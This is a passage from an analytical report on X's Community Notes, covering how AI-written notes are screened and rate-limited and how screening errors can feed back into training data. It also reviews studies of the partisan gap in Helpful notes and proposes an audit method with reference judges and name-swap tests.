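R Street proposes directing more raters to writers with high success rates. It counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a decision and estimated that 6,193 would become Helpful if enough people rated them. This estimate assumes the notes are as good as those that got a decision. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, only 27.9 percent of AI notes with at least 30 ratings were Helpful. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 7,040 notes would become Helpful. The true number could be higher, because R Street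 had already removed notes that X blocked for polarised ratings, but 6,193 looks much too high.

Li and colleagues propose ranking notes by content. Their system would group near-identical notes and show raters a few different ones, so that they don't have to judge several versions of the same argument. They also suggest reusing approved notes on similar posts. Meta already copies notes to identical or nearly identical posts within the same app if enough contributors agree.

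If a model ranks a good note too low, raters can still find it, and their ratings will show that the ranking was wrong, but by then most people may have seen the post.

### How X screens AI notes

X's developer documentation describes the AI interface as a pilot and says a draft can be evaluated before it is submitted. Before it can publish, a new AI writer must pass three checks on its 50 most recent test notes. Two of the checks require that at least 95 percent of the notes have working links and that a classifier find at least 98 percent free of harassment or abuse.

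The remaining check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model that X trained on raters' verdicts and the reasons they ticked. It predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion, so it could reproduce any partisan misuse of the "opinion" box. At least 15 of the 50 notes must score above the lowest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 15 may score below the lowest twentieth. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, however, only 5 failed this check, while 32 went on to publish.

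After that, X limits how many notes each account can submit per day, based on its hit rate. The hit rate is the account's number of Helpful notes minus its number of Not Helpful notes, divided by its total number of notes. An account with a hit rate of 10 percent can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 percent can submit 500.

This can turn a modest difference in approval into a large difference in output. If AI writers' hit rates matched the publication rates around the 2024 US election, one that wrote only about the election (6.9 percent) could submit 28 notes a day, while one that covered all subjects (14.7 percent) could submit 191. In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a bot that covers only US politics and says this focus will probably give it a low helpfulness rating.

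The Community Writer uses one model to predict which posts are likely to get a Helpful note, and it skips many of the others. After it drafts a note, several "rejectors" check the draft. One is a version of Grok trained to predict Helpful status. Another compares the draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures, and a third checks whether the images in the post match those in the cited source.

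In June 2026 the Community Writer drafted notes for about 195,500 posts across its four main feeds, counting a post once for each feed it appeared in. It submitted notes for 37,570 of them, or 19 percent. Many of the withheld drafts were probably poor, since even among the posts with submitted notes, only 9 percent got a note rated Helpful. But X hasn't published how often the rejectors stop good notes about each party.

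The screening continues after submission. Every 60 seconds, another model checks the ratings and deletes notes that it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. It takes into account which side the raters are on, without which early votes could easily mislead it. For example, if three of the forty sceptics rated the ballot note first, all three would reject it about half the time.

Human writers provide a partial check on the model that selects posts. On the largest feed, the posts available to the Community Writer included 73.4 percent of those that got a Helpful human note. After the model filtered the feed, that share fell to 55.8 percent, so the model had dropped about a quarter of the posts on the feed that people managed to correct. Miller and colleagues could measure this only because people wrote notes without going through the filter. Li and colleagues see a risk that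 human writers will lose interest as AI notes multiply, which would weaken this check.

### How a screening error can persist

Suppose contributors write 1,000 equally helpful notes correcting party A's supporters and 1,000 correcting party B's. A screening model passes 900 of the first group and 750 of the second. Raters approve all 1,650, so the model appears to work perfectly. The 350 notes it withheld get no ratings, so the rating data doesn't show that 250 of them corrected party B's supporters. When developers train the next model on the rated notes, about 55 percent of the helpful examples correct party A's supporters and 45 percent correct party B's.

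A series of small errors could produce this gap. If three filters each passed 96.5 percent of the good notes about party A and 91 percent of those about party B, and their errors were independent, together they would pass about 90 percent and 75 percent. Filters trained on the same ratings would often reject the same notes, so the combined gap would probably be smaller.

The new training data don't necessarily make the next screen worse. Suppose the old screen also let through 200 unhelpful notes about each party. The share of helpful notes would then be 82 percent for party A and 79 percent for party B, a gap that would push a model only slightly toward scoring notes about party B lower. If contributors keep writing 1,000 good notes about each party and the pass rates don't change, the original error persists and the split stays at 55 to 45.

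The imbalance grows if the screen affects how much people write. If contributors propose only as many notes about each party as passed in the previous round, the second round yields 810 notes about party A and 563 about party B, a split of 59 to 41. In the third round, the split is 63 to 37. X's daily limits could have a similar effect on AI writers, because those with a lower hit rate can submit fewer notes.

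A platform can break the loop by sending raters a random sample of the withheld notes. With a 10 percent sample, raters would see about 10 of the good notes withheld about party A and 25 of those about party B. Developers would count each of these notes ten times in training, because it stands for ten withheld notes. This would add about 100 notes to party A's 900 and 250 to party B's 750, restoring the balance. Chance would typically shift these estimates by 30 to 50 notes, which is small enough to leave the gap of 150 visible.

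Releasing a random share of withheld drafts would take up some of the raters' time. On X's June figures, releasing 10 percent of the Community Writer's withheld drafts would add almost 16,000 notes a month, but releasing 1 percent would add only about 1,600, increasing its submissions by 4 percent. The Community Writer already makes a similar random choice when it selects 10 percent of posts for a possible second note, although those notes have passed the rejectors.

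### Lowering the reach of posts

Notes do not change a post's reach on Meta's platforms or TikTok, and no public document from X appears to describe a model that lowers a post's reach because it predicts the post will get a Helpful note. But the model that selects posts for the Community Writer makes this prediction, so using it to lower reach would be technically easy.

A score that works well for choosing which posts to write notes on could do a lot of damage if a platform used it to reduce posts' reach. In June, the model selected 116,649 posts on the largest feed, and the Community Writer got a Helpful note onto 946 of them, fewer than 1%. Others may have written Helpful notes on some of the rest, but reducing the reach of every selected post would still penalise many that never got one. When the model is used for drafting, the same mistakes only waste some computing and produce a few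 unnecessary notes.

A stricter cut-off would reduce the number of mistakes but might not make them less politically slanted. The model's inputs include how many notes an author's earlier posts received and how raters judged those notes. If past raters were quicker to approve notes about one party, its supporters would get higher scores and lose more reach. Fewer people would then see their posts and request or rate notes on them, so the platform would collect less evidence that could show the penalty was wrong.

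## Judging whether unequal outcomes show bias

When notes appear on one party's posts more often than on the other's, that party's supporters tend to blame biased raters, while its opponents reply that its posts are misleading more often. The counts fit both explanations, and X's data don't include how often each party posts something misleading.

### The gap between Republicans and Democrats on X

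*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found 2.3 times as many Helpful notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. The study covered English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024 that called a post misleading. The researchers used two methods to infer each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed. If the methods disagreed or one was unavailable, GPT-4o mini inferred the party from the poster's 500 latest posts. The researchers kept only posters on whom at least two of the three methods agreed, which left 218,382 notes.

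| | Republicans' posts | Democrats' posts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.50 |
| Proposed notes that became Helpful | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.54 |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.31 |

The last ratio is the product of the other two, so about half of the gap arises when people write notes and half when others rate them. The difference at the rating stage remained after the researchers adjusted for the post's topic and its author's follower count, verified status and posting volume. The overall gap was widest on health, where Republicans' posts received 81.9 percent of the Helpful notes, and narrowest on the economy, where they received 63.7 percent.

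Republicans might get more notes simply because they post more. Renault and colleagues tested this with a random sample of 474,394 English posts containing the word "the". Democrats had written more of them than Republicans, even after Elon Musk bought the platform. This rules out the number of posts as the explanation, but it doesn't show whose posts spread widely, and those are the posts contributors mostly see. If Republicans wrote 60 percent of the widely seen posts, they would get 1.5 times as many notes as Democrats even if both parties were equally accurate.

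The other explanation is that Democrats outnumber Republicans among contributors. Renault and colleagues reply that the bridging rule should then reject many one-sided notes about Republicans, so the Republican share should be lower among Helpful notes than among proposed notes. Instead, it is 60 percent among proposed notes and 70 percent among Helpful ones. They conclude that the gap can't be due to political bias among raters.

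This is a good argument against the idea that Democrats simply outvote Republicans. But it depends on the assumptions that the surviving posts are representative of all posts, that contributors cover both parties' misleading posts equally well, and that the bridging rule is equally hard to meet for notes about each side.

### Deleted posts

X's data don't include the author of the post under a note. Researchers have to look up the post, which they can't do once its author has deleted it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that users had deleted 33.4 percent of posts with a Helpful note by the time of their study, compared with 15.1 percent of posts whose notes had another status. If Democrats delete corrected posts more often than Republicans do, the remaining posts exaggerate the gap between the parties.

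In the researchers' own US data, 12.9 percent of right-leaning authors' posts with proposed notes had a note rated Helpful, compared with 8.3 percent for left-leaning authors. The researchers show that authors deleting their posts could alone produce these figures. If the true rate were 13 percent for both sides, left-leaning authors would need to have deleted 48.5 percent of their posts with Helpful notes, and right-leaning authors 16 percent.

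Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then estimated the actual deletion rates. X's model gives a note factor even to notes on deleted posts, so they used the factor's sign to guess the post author's side. By this measure, authors had deleted 45.2 percent of left-leaning posts with Helpful notes and 35.9 percent of right-leaning ones, a much smaller gap than in their hypothetical case. After correcting for deletions, they put the true rates at 11.8 percent for the left and 15.6 percent for the right, although their formula gives 16.1 percent for the right.

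If the same deletion rates applied, Renault and colleagues' ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 2.0. For deletion to explain the whole gap, Democrats would need to have deleted 72 percent of their posts with Helpful notes. The correction to 2.0 may be too small, because the note factor places about one post in six on the wrong side, which makes the two deletion rates look more alike than they are. Allowing for this would lower the ratio to roughly 1.8.

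Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also included notes on deleted posts and divided all notes by the sign of the note factor. Both sides' notes then reached Helpful status about equally often, which is harder to reconcile with a real difference. But Helpful notes tend to have factors near zero, where the sign is a less reliable indicator of the author's party, so this comparison could miss a real gap.

### Coverage and the bridging rule

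The bridging rule can reject weak notes, but it can only choose from what contributors write, so unequal outcomes can reflect differences in the quality of proposed notes. Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 misleading posts. Contributors propose 600 accurate notes on the Republican posts, but only 300 accurate notes and 300 weak ones on the Democratic posts. If half of the accurate notes and none of the weak ones become Helpful, Republican posts get 300 Helpful notes and Democratic posts get 150. The Republican share rises from 50 percent of proposed notes to 67 percent of Helpful ones because contributors wrote worse notes on Democratic posts, even though both parties' supporters wrote the same number of misleading posts and the raters made no partisan errors.

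*Request a Note*, by Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, offers a partial test of coverage using 98,685 English posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Posts by the most Republican accounts had about 11 percent higher odds of getting a note than posts by the most Democratic accounts, after adjustment for topic, GPT-4.1's estimate of how misleading the post was, and other features. The researchers say this could reflect either partisan selection or a difference in what the two groups post.

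The adjustment may also hide part of the difference. One feature scores authors by how many false statements the fact-checking site PolitiFact has recorded from the politicians and other public figures they follow. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that people with high scores are more likely to be conservative. Adjusting for this score therefore removes some of the effect of party and makes the result depend on PolitiFact's judgments. The choice of posts also matters. Chuai and colleagues cite research showing that users disproportionately request notes on Democrats' posts, while contributors more often write notes on Republicans' posts.

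The rule could also favour one side even if party isn't part of its formula. Suppose a note needs an average approval of 70 percent across Republicans and Democrats, and each group approves 90 percent of accurate notes about the other. If Republicans approve 55 percent of accurate notes about their own side and Democrats only 45 percent, a typical accurate note about a Republican averages 72.5 percent and passes, while one about a Democrat averages 67.5 percent and fails.

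The limited evidence available doesn't suggest that X's rule is harder on Republicans. In the Birdwatch pilot, notes by Republicans had an average approval of 65 percent across the two parties, compared with 54.5 percent for notes by Democrats. Since each party mostly checked the other, notes about Democrats probably reached Helpful status more easily. Among notes that cite professional fact-checks, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 26.9 percent of those by right-leaning contributors reached Helpful status, compared with 17.6 percent of those by left-leaning contributors. But neither comparison controls for the accuracy of the notes, and right-leaning contributors may cite fact-checkers only when the case is especially clear.

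### Why a ratio alone decides nothing

If we ignore notes on accurate posts, the number of notes a party receives is its number of posts, times the share that are misleading, times the share of those that the system catches. Many combinations give the same ratio. In each row below, both parties write 10,000 posts:

| | Misleading posts (D / R) | Share caught (D / R) | Notes (D / R) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
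| Equal treatment, different posts | 400 / 920 | 50% / 50% | 200 / 460 | 2.3 |
| Equal posts, harsher on Republicans | 400 / 400 | 30% / 69% | 120 / 276 | 2.3 |
| Different posts, easier on Republicans | 400 / 1,600 | 50% / 28.75% | 200 / 460 | 2.3 |

In the last row, Republicans get 2.3 times as many notes even though the system misses a larger share of their misleading posts.

To tell these cases apart, we need to estimate the misleading rates without using the notes. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election and half a pro-Biden one. Twitter later suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, according to a press release about the study, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased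 policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024). The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, whether professional fact-checkers or a politically balanced group of ordinary people rated the sites. It had still shared more of these links when only Republicans' ratings were used.

Politicians show a similar difference. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that the share of Republicans' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022, according to one of the two databases it used. The Democrats' share stayed below 1 percent.

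These findings make it likely that a real difference in posting explains a good part of the gap in notes. They don't show how large that part is, because a link to an unreliable site isn't necessarily misleading, and many misleading posts contain no link. Renault and colleagues have shown a large disparity, but they haven't ruled out that rater bias contributes to it.

### An audit in six steps

An auditor who wanted to measure that contribution could proceed in this order:

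1. Define the groups and decide whether to count notes, posts, accounts or views.
2. Get verdicts on a sample of posts from people outside the rater pool.
3. Compare how often each group's misleading posts escape a note and how often its accurate posts get one.
4. Check whether a note with a given score is equally likely to be accurate for each group.
5. Swap the party or nationality in otherwise identical notes and see whether the ratings change.
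6. Report how much the results could vary.

The result depends on the method used in the first step. Renault and colleagues' ratio is 1.7 or 2.1 if they use only one of the two methods based on whom people follow, and 2.3 if they combine methods. The combined method may be more accurate, but it also relies partly on what people post, so it could be better at recognising Republicans who post the most extreme things.

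The ratio also depends on whether one counts notes, posts or accounts. Renault and colleagues describe their figures of 13,658 and 5,911 as counts of posts, but the two add up to the number of Helpful notes, and a post can have several. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's US figures, which count posts, imply a ratio of about 2.1. Nudo and colleagues reused Renault and colleagues' dataset and report that its posts came from 18,251 Republican and 20,889 Democratic accounts. Dividing notes by accounts gives 0.75 Helpful notes per Republican account and 0.28 per Democratic one, a ratio of 2.6.

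The party whose posts attract the most proposed notes may not be the one with the most Helpful notes. SynoSys' *Do Community Notes have a party preference?* analysed almost 9,000 German-language notes. The Greens' posts attracted more notes than any other party's, but few of those became Helpful, and the published notes showed no clear political trend.

### Who should judge the posts?

Professional fact-checkers are the obvious choice for the second step because they research each claim, but many people distrust them. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased.

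Research on this suspicion is mixed. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (2025) counted how often fact-checkers examined each member of Congress from 2018 to 2021. Prominent members got more checks, but Republicans didn't get more than Democrats. Chuai and colleagues, however, cite studies that found partisan asymmetries in what PolitiFact and Snopes choose to check. Both findings are about which statements fact-checkers choose, but in an audit the auditor chooses the posts. The audit depends instead on fact-checkers judging both sides' posts by the same standard, which the study of Congress doesn't test.

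Fact-checkers also disagree with each other. Allen and colleagues had three of them research 207 articles that Facebook's systems had selected as candidates for checking. All three gave the same verdict on only 49.3 percent of the articles. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. An audit therefore needs several fact-checkers per post. They also shouldn't know who wrote the post.

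A politically balanced panel of ordinary people is the main alternative. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans online, who read only each article's headline and opening. When they also saw the publisher's name, the average rating from 22 people correlated with the fact-checkers' average rating at 0.66, slightly higher than the average correlation between fact-checkers (0.62). Panels of 26 ranked a true article above one that wasn't true 86 percent of the time.

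This result may not reassure anyone who distrusts fact-checkers, because the researchers tested the panel by its agreement with them. If fact-checkers lean one way, a panel that agrees with them may lean the same way. Democrats on the panel agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did. They may have been better at the task or shared the fact-checkers' politics, and the study can't distinguish these explanations. In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox*, researchers who had run their own test of crowds called the results encouraging but were more cautious about them.

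A panel's ordinary mistakes can also badly distort an audit. When Allen and colleagues used panels of 26 to sort articles into true and not true, the panels were right 74 to 83 percent of the time, depending on how many of the articles the fact-checkers had disagreed about. Suppose a panel correctly judges about 80 percent of misleading posts and about 80 percent of accurate ones. In the first row of the table above, it would call 2,240 of the Democrats' posts misleading (320 correctly and 1,920 wrongly) and 2,552 of the Republicans' (736 correctly and 1,816 wrongly). The two parties would look almost equally misleading, and an auditor could mistake a fair system for one biased against Republicans.

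If the auditor knows the panel's error rates, a simple formula corrects for them:

true misleading rate = (rate the panel reports − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the Democrats, this gives (0.224 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 4 percent, which is the true rate. But the correction only works if the panel has the same error rates for both parties' posts. If the panel called 25 percent of Republicans' accurate posts misleading instead of 20 percent, it would add about 450 false alarms, nearly as many as the true difference of 520 misleading posts between the parties.

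An auditor would do better to use the panel to find doubtful posts, then have fact-checkers research those and a random sample of the rest. The auditor should report results separately for fact-checkers, a balanced panel and a panel from the party that gets more notes. If all three agree, as they did for news sites in Mosleh and colleagues' study, it is much harder to attribute the result to the choice of judges. A comparison between countries or religions needs panels balanced across those groups.

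### Missed posts and wrongful notes

With reference verdicts, the auditor can compute error rates for each group. Besides missed helpful notes and published unhelpful ones, Truong and colleagues measured the share of unhelpful notes that were published and the share of unpublished notes that were helpful. They didn't report these rates by political side, but the auditor could, using accuracy as the standard and posts as the unit.

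It would be natural to ask a fair system to make all these errors equally often for both parties. When the parties' misleading rates differ, that is generally impossible. In the table's first row, the system catches half of each party's misleading posts. Suppose it also wrongly puts notes on 0.5 percent of each party's accurate posts:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts that get a note | 200 of 400 (50%) | 460 of 920 (50%) |
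| Accurate posts that get a note | 48 of 9,600 (0.5%) | 45 of 9,080 (0.5%) |
| Notes that are on accurate posts | 48 of 248 (19%) | 45 of 505 (9%) |

The system treats misleading posts alike and accurate posts alike, yet a note on a Democrat's post is twice as likely to be a mistake. The reason is a version of Bayes' rule:

odds that a note is deserved = odds that a post is misleading × (share of misleading posts noted / share of accurate posts noted)

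If the last term is the same for both parties but the odds that a post is misleading differ, the result must also differ. The result can be the same for both only if their posts are misleading at equal rates or the system never puts a note on an accurate post.

Equalizing one measure makes another unequal. To make notes on Democrats' posts as reliable as notes on Republicans' posts while still catching half of the misleading posts, the system would have to cut its wrongful notes on Democrats from 48 to 20. Accurate Republican posts would then be more than twice as likely as accurate Democratic posts to get a note. Giving both parties the same number of notes would be worse, because Democrats wrote only 400 misleading posts. Giving them 505 notes, one per post, would put at least 105 on accurate posts.

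The first two rows are more useful than the third for judging rater bias, because a difference in how often the parties' posts are misleading doesn't automatically change them. But they can still differ between parties without rater bias if one party's falsehoods are easier to spot. Suppose raters catch 70 percent of blatant falsehoods and 20 percent of subtle ones, whoever posts them. If 80 percent of one party's misleading posts are blatant and 40 percent of the other's are, they catch 60 percent of the first party's misleading posts and 40 percent of the second's. The auditor should therefore compare misleading posts that are about equally hard to spot, such as one party's invented quotes with the other's.

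### What a score means for each group

In the fourth step, the auditor checks for a double standard at the cut-off. The auditor takes notes that only just reached Helpful status, say with intercepts between 0.40 and 0.45, and asks the reference judges how many are accurate. If 90 percent of those about Democrats are accurate but only 70 percent of those about Republicans are, the platform is holding notes about Democrats to a higher standard.

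An auditor should compare the accuracy of notes that barely pass the cut-off, because the average accuracy of all published notes can differ between parties even when raters hold both to the same standard. Suppose 80 percent of the notes that barely pass are accurate for each party, which indicates that the standard is the same. If one party also posts many blatant falsehoods, the notes on those will score far above the cut-off and nearly all be accurate, raising the average accuracy of notes about that party. The same check works for a model that screens notes before anyone rates them, provided that the auditor also sees a sample of the notes it withheld.

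### Swapping the names

Unlike all the steps so far, a swap test, such as the experiment with swapped party names described earlier, doesn't require reference judges. Base rates can't affect its result because the experimenter decides how many notes concern each side.

The experiment by Juncosa and colleagues shows how to find suitable posts. All of its posts mentioned Democrats or Republicans, had at least two notes calling them misleading, and made sense without a video or link. But the posts favouring Democrats differed in content from those favouring Republicans, which could explain any difference in ratings. A swap test would instead use two versions of each post. To test for nationality bias, one version could make a false claim about Argentina's inflation and the other could make the same claim about Chile's, both with invented figures. Raters would need to be told afterwards that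 the posts weren't real.

The auditor should then run the ratings through the aggregation rule. If Democrats and Republicans each lower their approval by 20 points when a note hurts their own side, both groups are biased, but the scores of both versions fall by the same amount. The rule would then reject accurate notes about both parties equally often. If Democrats lower their approval by 30 points and Republicans by 10, the rule will reject accurate notes about Democrats more often.

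The swap test can also show how much rater bias matters on the live platform. The auditor could adjust the real ratings by the amounts measured in the experiment, rerun X's published code and recount the Helpful notes. If the ratio moved only from 2.3 to 2.2, rater bias would explain little of the imbalance. This assumes that volunteers rating real posts behave like people in an experiment, so X's own contributors would make the best participants.

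### How certain the answer can be

Notes are not independent of each other, because a few accounts attract so many of them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that posts by 1,000 accounts received 35.8 percent of all proposed notes, and Elon Musk's posts alone received more than 19,000. If every note counted as independent evidence, the uncertainty interval around Renault and colleagues' ratio would be about 2.2 to 2.4. Their published interval corresponds to a wider, more realistic range of 2.0 to 2.7.

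Telling an error rate of 50 percent from one of 55 percent takes about 1,600 misleading posts per party, the same number of cases as for approval rates. If only 4 percent of posts are misleading, an auditor would have to check about 40,000 randomly sampled posts per party to find that many. The auditor can check fewer by sampling suspicious posts more heavily, but then needs to give those posts less weight in the results and still check some that looked harmless.

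A larger sample doesn't make up for deleted posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) recovered some deleted posts' records from the Community Notes Leaderboard, but only 78 had usable posting histories. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recommend saving posts as soon as someone proposes a note, before the author can react to a published correction. For older data, an auditor can only report results under several assumptions about deletion, such as the range from 1.8 to 2.3 for Renault and colleagues' ratio.
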